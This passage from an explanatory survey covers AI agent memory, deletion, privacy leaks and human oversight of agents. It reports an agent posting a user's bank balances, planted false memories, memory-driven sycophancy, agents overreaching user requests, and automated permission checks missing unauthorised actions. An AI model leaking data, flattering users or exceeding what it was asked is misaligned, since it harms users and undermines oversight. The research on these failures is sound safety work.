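| What the agent holds | If it deletes only the message | If the deletion propagates |
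|---|---|---|
| The postdoc's message | Gone | Gone |
| The monthly summary | Still mentions the hospital | Rewritten without it |
| The search entry for the summary | Still leads to the old text | Rebuilt from the new summary |
| The rule against Thursday meetings | Stays, with no stated reason | Stays only if the postdoc wants it |

With the narrower deletion, a student who asks in June why the group never meets on Thursdays could learn about the postdoc's treatment. Some memory systems only lower an old item's ranking instead of deleting it, so the right question can still retrieve it.

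The survey describes a method by Zhao and colleagues that withdraws everything derived from a deleted item and restores only the parts that pass a check. It cut the use of invalid memories to nearly zero. However, it needs a record of which items each memory was derived from, and summarising often destroys that record. A permanent, tamper-proof log would preserve the record, but it would also keep the information the postdoc wanted erased.

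Current systems are very poor at following such connections. The survey reports a benchmark by Jung and colleagues that tests whether updating or removing an entry carries through to the entries that depend on it. On two of its task types, systems scored 3% (Cascade) and 1% (Absence).

Products have similar gaps. In ChatGPT, a memory summary made from a conversation can last for 30 days after the user deletes the conversation, according to OpenAI help pages described in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026). This delay is much less serious than keeping the information permanently, but users may assume that everything has gone because the conversation disappears from the screen at once.

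WebWire's December 2026 press release *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?* reports a more serious case, in which an investigation in October found that a personal agent's "Forget" function hid messages from the user without erasing them. The release does not name the agent.

Running an assistant on one's own phone does not solve the problem either. Researchers at Georgia Tech built ORISA, a forensic tool that recovers deleted conversations from AI apps that run on Android phones. In one experiment, it recovered 26 facts that a user had shared, while the original session could access only 14 (Keverenge, 2026, *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted*). The tool needs forensic access to the phone's data, and the experiment does not show that anyone could recover chats from an online service the same way.

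### A pilot test of seven memory systems

Ding and colleagues designed the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (pilot version AOEP-v0) to test what happens to stored items when circumstances change. In one episode, a user saves a billing detail, the system restarts and receives the same message again, a collaborator proposes a different value, and the owner then asks for deletion. A system fails if the deleted value remains in a summary, even if its final answer is correct.

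The protocol describes each event with information that an ordinary note lacks:

- a key that identifies repeated messages
- links to earlier items that the event replaces or contradicts
- a version number for the permission in force, which rises whenever the permission changes
- a trust level for the source
- limits on how long the system may keep the item and who may see it

The researchers ran seven systems through nine episodes, including leaks between users, outdated permissions and false information from a tool. The test harness sent events one at a time, without details that would give away the correct outcome. It then sent neutral questions, rebuilt each system's state from the answers and checked that state against fixed rules. The tests included 15 obligations, such as recording a deletion or reporting a conflict between two people, and 41 checks for things that should not happen,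 such as revealing a deleted value.

| System | Obligations met (of 15) | Prohibitions kept (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that follows the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| All event text, most recent first | 7 | 40 |
| All events in the context window | 7 | 40 |
| Embedding search | 7 | 40 |
| Researchers' imitation of the product Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself, run locally | 3 | 36 |

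The two scores are separate because a system that stores nothing cannot leak anything. When the checks are combined, the system without memory passed 77 of 92 and Mem0 passed 73, so a single score would have ranked the system without memory above Mem0.

The three systems that kept the original text met only the obligations that a language model could work out by reading, such as recognizing whether somebody had deleted a value. The two that reduced events to short facts did worse, probably because they discarded details the questions were about.

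Plain text has no dedicated field for the current version of a permission or the trust level of a source. The survey finds the same gap in a format for exchanging memories between vendors. The format supports remembering, recalling, forgetting, merging and expiring text, but it has no fields for permission versions, trust levels or which item replaced which.

The pilot was small, and the five ordinary memory systems all relied on Qwen2.5-7B, an old and weak model. The researchers wrote the rules that the reference program followed, so its perfect score shows only that a system can satisfy them. The results are weak evidence of how often commercial agents fail, but they identify information that a better model could not recover if the memory system never saved it.

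### Controls in current products

The survey also compares the public documentation of several products. ChatGPT users can view, change and delete saved memories, turn memory off, or hold a temporary chat. But they have to manage saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps separately. Microsoft's Copilot can show users what it remembers and let them change or remove it. The location of a Claude Code memory file shows whether it applies to one project, one user or a whole organisation.

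These controls mostly go no further than editing memories or turning them off. The documentation rarely describes a way to trace a derived memory, see which permission was in force when the system wrote it, or find the outside actions it influenced. Komando (2026), in *How to see and delete what ChatGPT remembers about you*, also warns that ChatGPT's Memory Summary may leave out some of what the assistant remembers from past chats.

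People also need to know that an agent has stored memories before they can review them. The survey cites an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real assistants, in which Dash and colleagues found that the systems had created 96% of the entries without the user's authorisation. In a separate interview study, users did not fully understand how such memory works and wanted detailed control over it.

People may not check an agent's memory even when they wrote it and can open it. Sam Illingworth, a writer on AI and education, told an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Useful material in the field then began to appear as preprints and company reports, and for months the tool filtered it out. Illingworth (2026) explains in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* that the tool never produced an error message, and the only symptom was the missing material. Illingworth found the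 rule after colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have caught.

Illingworth also describes an Anthropic experiment in which two models played the video game *Pokémon Red*. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. Two games are little evidence about memory in general, but a person could read nine files in a few minutes and would be unlikely to review 413.

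### Outdated rules and broken corrections

Illingworth's rule is an example of an old instruction overriding new evidence. The experiments with tools that stopped working without warning showed that such records can leave an agent worse off than one with no memory. Correcting the record may not be enough. Ding and colleagues cite research in which agents violated a user's earlier correction most of the time, even when it was in front of them.

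The damage is harder to repair if the agent has kept a conclusion but lost the evidence for it. The survey describes an experiment by Kwon in which such a memory made the agent confidently wrong and impossible to correct, and was worse than an empty memory. Saving the source before the conclusion fixed the problem.

### Bank balances in a company Slack

Private information can leak when an agent uses it in the wrong setting. In August 2026, the AI company xAI launched a product that gives users a team of agents with their own computer. According to xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), the agents sign in to the user's existing tools, remember conversations and contact the user only when they need approval.

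In October, Grok Bot posted chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending on Slack, his company's messaging service. Tangermann (2026) covered Mac's account of the incident in *Man Says He Was Mortified*. Mac had asked the agent to review his accounts each month, and the post was its first report, according to WebWire. Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* that the leak happened because several agents shared one cloud computer.

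Deleting the balances from the agent's memory would have made the report impossible. The problem was who could see them. A record marked "show only to Shane Mac" might have helped, but only if a program had checked it before every post.

Researchers call the relevant standard contextual integrity, which means that information should stay within the setting it was shared for. The standard applies within a group as well as to outsiders. In the sediment group, the manager may know why the postdoc is away on Thursdays, but a student who uses the same agent should not. The survey found that researchers measure leaks much more often than they build systems to prevent them.

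### Planted memories and gradual permission

An agent can also store a false statement that someone planted deliberately. For instance, it might read on a supplier's website that the sediment group has already approved that supplier for large orders. If the agent saves this as a fact, the false approval could influence a purchase weeks later. Checking the manager's latest message for suspicious content would not help, because the false statement is already in memory.

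Summaries make this worse, since a claim from an unknown website can come to look like the agent's own knowledge. Louck proposes tying how much an item can influence actions to a verified record of its origin, which summarising cannot change. Joshi and colleagues instead save the evidence first and accept a fact only after checking it. Ding and colleagues point out that both defences add complications. A verified origin helps only if the original label was right, and storing all the evidence takes more space and time. Memory systems can also filter too strictly, as when Claude Sonnet 5 deleted a legitimate instruction in one of Letta's tests.

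An agent can come to assume permissions its user never gave, even without an attacker. The survey describes work by Xu and colleagues on ordinary conversations that gradually weaken an agent's habit of asking for confirmation. A user who often says they like a fast checkout may only want fewer screens, but after many such remarks the agent could treat the preference as permission to buy things without asking. No single remark grants that permission, so a person who reads the agent's notes one by one might not find anything wrong.

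### Agreement with a remembered opinion

Memory could also increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Suppose the postdoc has often said that a new dam caused the fall in river sediment. In May, the postdoc asks for a neutral review of the evidence, without mentioning the dam. An agent that remembers the opinion might still put the studies that support it first or describe the others as weaker.

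The survey discusses two problems that make this plausible. Models can use remembered information when the current request gives no reason to, even if the retrieval system works correctly. Tests of personalisation also usually treat an agent as better the more closely it follows a user's preferences, so a developer who improves an agent on such a test could reward it for following a preference that should not affect the answer.

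The postdoc would have trouble noticing this, because a biased review would look reasonable to someone who already agreed with it. Reading the agent's chain of thought may not help much, since monitors in OpenAI's tests were poor at detecting when a model had changed a moral judgment to match the user's. It would be better to run the same request with the stored opinion, without it, and with the opposite opinion. If the order or strength of the evidence changed, the memory would be the cause.

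Deleting everything the agent knows about the postdoc would go too far. The preferred meeting times are harmless, and an agent that knows about the dam theory can look for evidence against it. Labelling the theory as the postdoc's opinion, to be used only when relevant, would keep that benefit, but the model would still have to follow the label.

### Stores that record reasons for forgetting

A more thorough remedy is to build a store that records what each memory is and why the system kept or removed it. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, proposes one called MaRS. It separates memories of events, facts, relationships and tasks, and gives each one a source, a sensitivity score and a length. When the store exceeds its size limit, it applies one of six policies:

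- remove the oldest memories
- remove those that the agent has gone longest without using
- remove those with the lowest priority, which falls over time
- replace related memories with a summary
- remove memories at random
- combine several of these methods

An item's sensitivity can count against keeping it, and a log lets people see afterwards why the system removed something. In the sediment group, such a store might discard the reason for the postdoc's Thursday absences but keep the times.

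Alqithami compared the policies in 300 simulation runs with five different size limits. The score combined the coherence of the agents' behaviour, their success at goals, their memory of social facts, privacy and cost. The combined policy scored highest, at about 0.911. This suggests that an agent can forget selectively and still be useful. However, Alqithami designed both the store and the benchmark, and simulated characters may not object to the same losses as real users. The policies also choose what to remove when space runs out, whereas a person who asks for erasure wants a particular fact removed, regardless of how much space is left or how useful the fact is.

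Buyers also need a way to compare products. WebWire describes two tools for this that Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, developed with funding from Mozilla. The Agent Memory System Card is a standard form where developers state what a system stores, where it keeps it, and what users can view, edit and delete. The HEAMS test scores memory systems on performance, efficiency, privacy, user control and security, so that a developer cannot advertise accurate recall while ignoring the rest. The form depends on honest answers, but outsiders can use the test to check some of them.

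So far, both tools cover only memory that serves one person. Mila plans to study shared memory next, including who decides what the agent remembers and who can see it. The sediment group would face these questions if the postdoc asked the agent to erase a conversation that the manager needed for explaining an order.

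## Do people trust agents by the right amount?

Being able to inspect and correct an agent protects people only if they do it at the right moments. Trust itself is hard to observe, so most studies measure reliance, which can go wrong in two ways: a person can accept a bad action (overreliance) or reject a good one (underreliance). Each error has its own rate:

m = bad actions accepted / all bad actions

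f = good actions rejected / all good actions

If d is the share of actions that are bad, then

approval rate = d × m + (1 − d) × (1 − f)

### What an approval rate hides

A company can easily record how often users approve an agent's requests, but it can't tell from this rate whether they trust the agent too much or too little. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, and someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100%. The same problem arises when bad requests are more common, such as 30 in 1,000.

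| Reviewer | Bad actions accepted (of 30) | Good actions rejected (of 970) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| Rejects 30 requests at random | about 29 | about 29 | 97% |

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users approve by reflex. That is plausible, but the rate would also be 97% if 3% of the requests were bad and users rejected only those. To measure users' errors, researchers have to know which actions were bad, so they usually plant some bad ones.

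### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic reported such an experiment in August 2026. It compared people against "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

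The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers allowed, and the testers blocked six that the check allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
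| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). People caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the check missed were therefore probably harder for people to recognise too, which makes a person reading prompts a poor backup for the check.

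Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's blocking rate stayed the same. Fatigue may explain the decline, but so may learning, since someone who has read 50 harmless prompts in a row has good reason to expect another. A break would help only with fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. If the timing was not random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start.

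The study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when a command could delete their own files. The experiment also measured only overreliance. A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, and Anthropic gives no figure for the harmless commands that the testers or the check blocked in this study. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results when it made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans. The planted commands were clearly dangerous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an earlier version of the check on deliberately ambiguous tasks. It missed 81% of unauthorised actions, though they caution against comparing this figure directly with its results in ordinary use.

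Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. A better study would be unlikely to eliminate the gap of 75 percentage points on obvious dangers, but the size of the gap in ordinary work is uncertain.

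### Fewer prompts, more approvals

If people approve bad actions because they see too many prompts, showing them fewer prompts should help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

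One group approved or rejected every action and let through about 40% of the seven unrequested ones. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions and let through about 46%. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. These rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead.

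The rules failed mainly because people mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when the agent asked. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, at the time the agent took them. Some of those approvals may not be errors, because a user can be glad that an agent did something extra.

Yan's participants still did much better than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The prompts in Yan's study described everyday consequences, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command. People may find bad actions harder to notice when they are rare, as they are with a good agent.

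### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. But a rejection rate, like an approval rate, doesn't measure how carefully people check. Plans may need changing more often than single commands do, and a user may reject one just to add a detail.

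There is still good reason to expect people to be more useful at this stage, because a plan concerns the goal, which the person usually knows better than the agent. Judging a command takes technical knowledge, and the person often has to do it in the middle of other work. The sediment group's manager is more likely to notice that a plan charges equipment to the wrong grant than that a command deletes the wrong folder. People already seem to divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

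*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The researchers deliberately chose perfect plans for three tasks and flawed plans for the other three. They then scored how well people's trust in each plan matched its quality, from 0 to 1. Groups of participants scored between 0.75 and 0.97 on the perfect plans but only between 0.03 and 0.27 on the flawed ones, because most people trusted both kinds.

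About half of the participants could edit the plans. Their edits improved one flawed plan, which had combined two actions in a single step so that the agent carried out only one. But their edits also lowered the average quality of the perfect plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Under the same procedure, people both left bad steps in and changed good ones.

An agent can also carry out a sound plan badly. In one travel task the plan was perfect, but the agent usually chose a trip that didn't match the request. Letting people step in while the agent worked raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a wrong goal or a missing limit, but the agent's actions need a separate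 check.

### Confidence in code with hidden defects

Many people skip the individual steps and inspect the finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 programmers, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, a defect made the supplied checks fail. In the remaining two, a silent defect broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

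The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks they saw their results, and they then fixed more silent defects (51%, up from 28%), but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed.

Laziness was not the main reason participants missed defects. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks could not have revealed the problem. In one task, for example, the agent wrote code to total a member's bill that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not recognise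 what it meant.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic's testers also became less careful after a run of harmless prompts.

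### Does experience improve calibration?

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people's use of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

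Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* goes further and suggests that users develop "a more refined sense of when oversight is required". If so, their trust is becoming better calibrated, but at least four other explanations fit the same numbers.

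One possible explanation is that people are just changing a setting. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic cautions that part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to suit a preference for more independence (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reproduced by The Greek Courier, 2026). They may have had that preference from the beginning.

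Another is selection. People who disliked or distrusted the agent would probably have stopped long before the 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

Habit is a third possibility. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that run directly on their computer. Presumably some had judged those commands safe, while others were tired of the prompts.

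Finally, interruptions may rise because turns get longer. In Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions, one instruction from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert set off about 12. Suppose every user has a 1% chance of interrupting at each action, however good or bad it is. The chance of an interruption during a turn is then

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5% for five actions

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11% for 12 actions

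So the rate per turn could more than double without anyone getting better at spotting trouble. The study rated people's knowledge of the task, not their experience with the agent, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.

If users were becoming better calibrated, a growing share of their interruptions would stop actions that were going wrong. The published interruption rates don't show whether this happens. The Python study is a more direct test, and it found no detectable effect of experience with agents on how many silent defects people fixed. Python skill did have an effect, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. With 36 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit of experience with agents. A better test would plant the same errors in the same users' tenth and 750th sessions.

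Some evidence suggests that people adjust their attention sensibly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. But a third said they had become less careful over time. Taken together, the evidence suggests that experience leads people to delegate more, and that knowledge of the subject helps them notice mistakes.

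### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

An explanation should help a person accept good advice and reject bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in an influential paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which studied 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other.

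On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw the words behind its answer highlighted. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

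Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much better than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, whether or not it helps them judge the advice.

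A more recent experiment found a real benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with a model that was right 60% of the time. Their accuracy depends on how often they accepted its correct answers (a) and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the right one (r):

accuracy = 0.6a + 0.4r

| Support | Correct answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers put right (r) | Accuracy |
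|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

When people saw explanations written by a language model, their accuracy rose to 72.5%, higher than the model's own. They accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, though still fewer than half. Explanations can therefore help people judge when to rely on a model, as well as making them accept more of its answers. It is unclear why the model's explanations worked so well, since experts' explanations helped much less on the same questions. Experts' explanations had also brought no significant gain on LSAT questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

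The stated probabilities instead made people more sceptical of everything, so they corrected more wrong answers but rejected more correct ones, and accuracy did not improve. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with similar results, in which marking uncertain words reduced overreliance and often slowed people down, but did not reliably improve their choices overall.

Other recent studies found little or no effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or neither. Their confidence in their own decisions was almost identical in all three groups (between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7), and their self-reported reliance did not differ significantly. They were more confident when the AI expressed high certainty, which helps only if that certainty is accurate. General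 education about the technology may not help much either. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, found that explaining how language models work had no significant effect on trust or on people's confidence in their decisions.

Giving people evidence they can check themselves looks more promising than explanations alone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while visible inconsistencies and links to sources made them rely less on incorrect ones.

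### Green ticks on an agent's wrong answers

An agent's work is harder to explain than an answer to a logic question, because it may involve dozens of web pages and small decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) worked with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and shows a record of its steps. In an early study, 12 people used it for tasks such as calculating how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer, and participants found the record long and tiring to check.

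The researchers then designed a clearer display. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and linked each one to the relevant screenshot. Another 12 people used both the old and new displays to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, too small a difference to mean much with so few people. The reported averages also let us calculate each of the two errors separately.

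| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 24) | 11 | 11 |
| Right answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The new display did not reduce overreliance. People who found an error found it faster, but those who missed one were more confident that the answer was right. The marks were based on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly counted a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. In an earlier round of testing, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

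A display built from an agent's own account repeats any errors in that account. The sediment group's manager could have seen a list of ticks beside the €4,000 centrifuge, including one for "suitable for the group's samples", and approved it with more confidence than before. A link to the manufacturer's page on tube sizes would have been more useful, if the manager opened it.

### Evidence of undertrust

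Most research on agents looks for overreliance, but people also reject good work. In the LSAT experiment, participants who saw only the model's answer rejected 37.5% of its correct answers. Of the participants whose comments Bansal and colleagues analysed, 22% said they had mostly ignored the AI. Explanations do not always correct this. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which people still relied too little on a model even after it explained itself.

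It is harder to establish whether people undertrust agents in everyday work. Anthropic concluded from its February data that "existing models are capable of more autonomy than they exercise in practice", according to the copy posted in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. Its report makes a comparison with METR's time horizon, which was about five hours at the time. But that measure allows for failure half the time, so a user who needs the agent to be right 95% of the time would be sensible to give it much shorter tasks. Anthropic also earns more when people delegate more, so independent evidence would be useful.

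In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, about 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% would never let it read email or other personal information, and 22% want to be asked for permission every time. These refusals limit what an agent can do, since it cannot arrange a meeting from emails it cannot read. They show too little trust only if the agent would have handled the data safely, and agents do not always do so, as when Grok Bot leaked bank balances.

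Many of the same practitioners rely heavily on agents once they start using them. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve them by default. Respondents could choose more than one description, and people tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

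Seventy-three per cent of the respondents believed they fully understood what their agents do, yet 63% sometimes doubted that an agent was taking the actions it claimed. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 82% were more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. Both preferences limit the harm from misplaced trust, even if nobody spots the one bad request among hundreds.

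## What makes people and agents work well together?

Limits on an agent's permissions reduce the harm it can do, but people use agents to get better work, or the same work sooner. For that, the person and the agent need common ground. Each needs to know the other's goals, information and actions, and to know that they share this understanding. According to the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, people build common ground when one person presents something and the other gives evidence of having understood it.

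A nod is often enough to show that a colleague has understood an instruction, but an agent's "Understood" is weak evidence that it has the right goal, because a model can write the word either way. In March, the sediment group's agent could have replied to the manager with the note it was about to save, "approval limit now €2,000", and the manager could then have supplied the missing terms.

### Twelve communication problems

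Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to agents in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*. They use "common ground" to mean practical agreement about the task and its likely outcomes, without assuming that an agent understands as a person does. They list twelve problems, shown here by stage with examples from the sediment group.

| Stage | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | What the agent should achieve | "Tidy the data folder" could mean renaming files or deleting duplicates |
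| Before | Which preferences it should respect | It picks the cheapest courier for samples that must stay cold |
| Before | What it can do | The postdoc assumes it can open a password-protected archive |
| Before | What it is about to do | It deletes old measurements before anyone can object |
| During | What it is doing now | A supplier runs out of stock, and it switches to another without telling anyone |
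| During and after | What side effects it has had | It opens a credit account to get a discount |
| After | Whether it achieved the goal | It delivers a literature review that leaves out an important author |
| After | What it should do differently next time | It stops booking Friday meetings, but only for one week |
| Throughout | How people can verify its behaviour | Nobody can tell which data file a chart came from |
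| Throughout | How it can behave consistently | It checks its statistics one day and not the next |
| Throughout | How much detail to give | It sends 40 updates a day |
| Throughout | Which past interactions to draw on | It applies last year's sampling plan to a new river |

Most of the paper's cases are imaginary, but one real case shows how hard it is to convey what an agent can do. When asked to chart a public dataset about leaves, ChatGPT plotted simulated data instead. It could browse the web, but the tool that ran its code had no internet access. A user who knew only that ChatGPT could browse would have expected it to plot the real data.

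Updates that help users follow an agent's work can also cause them to miss important information. Bansal and colleagues want agents to get permission before expensive or irreversible steps and to let users follow the work as it happens. But they imagine a user who receives so many updates about social media posts that they miss the one about a post the agent has moved to the day of a sensitive event. They suggest that the agent should perhaps just go ahead with cheap, expected steps.

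Some misunderstandings will happen anyway. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 principles from 106 papers. One is that the person and the agent should share the work of repairing a misunderstanding. Another is that consistency matters more than accuracy, because people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. A group can correct for an agent that always forgets that the clocks change in spring, but if the agent gets one meeting in fifty wrong for no visible reason, somebody has to check all fifty.

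### An agent that teaches people about itself

An agent could also help people understand how it works. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should work out what the user knows and misunderstands, and use this over several turns of conversation to help the user understand the model better. The paper compares this to a good teacher, who judges success by what the student has understood. "Inspective" methods, such as probes, instead examine the model's internals without its help.

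Suppose the postdoc asks about the February edit. If the agent has noticed that the postdoc knows statistics but little about software testing, it could explain the test as a comparison with an expected value. It could then ask what value the postdoc would expect and use the answer to identify what the postdoc had misunderstood.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge the main limit, which is that a conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive. Inspective methods may therefore suit high-stakes safety work better. They suggest questioning a model while altering its activations and looking for contradictions in its answers, but this is only a proposal. The conversational approach is also hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method, so two users will get different explanations.

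Cooperation may not be enough either. An agent may be willing to teach the postdoc about itself but be wrong, as the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained often were. The postdoc could then end up more confident but with a worse understanding of the agent. A fair test would check whether people predict the agent's behaviour better after the conversation than before it.

### Are people and AI better together?

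Researchers make two comparisons to find out whether working together pays off. They compare people who have an AI's help with people alone, and also with whichever of the two, person or AI, does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made both comparisons with 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put the results on a common scale called Hedges' g, which is roughly

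g = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

In October 2026, the same team published an update on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
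| The better of person and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helped people do better, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. This may depend on which one was better. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept the AI's answer. This would fit the finding that skilled programmers catch more of an agent's hidden defects.

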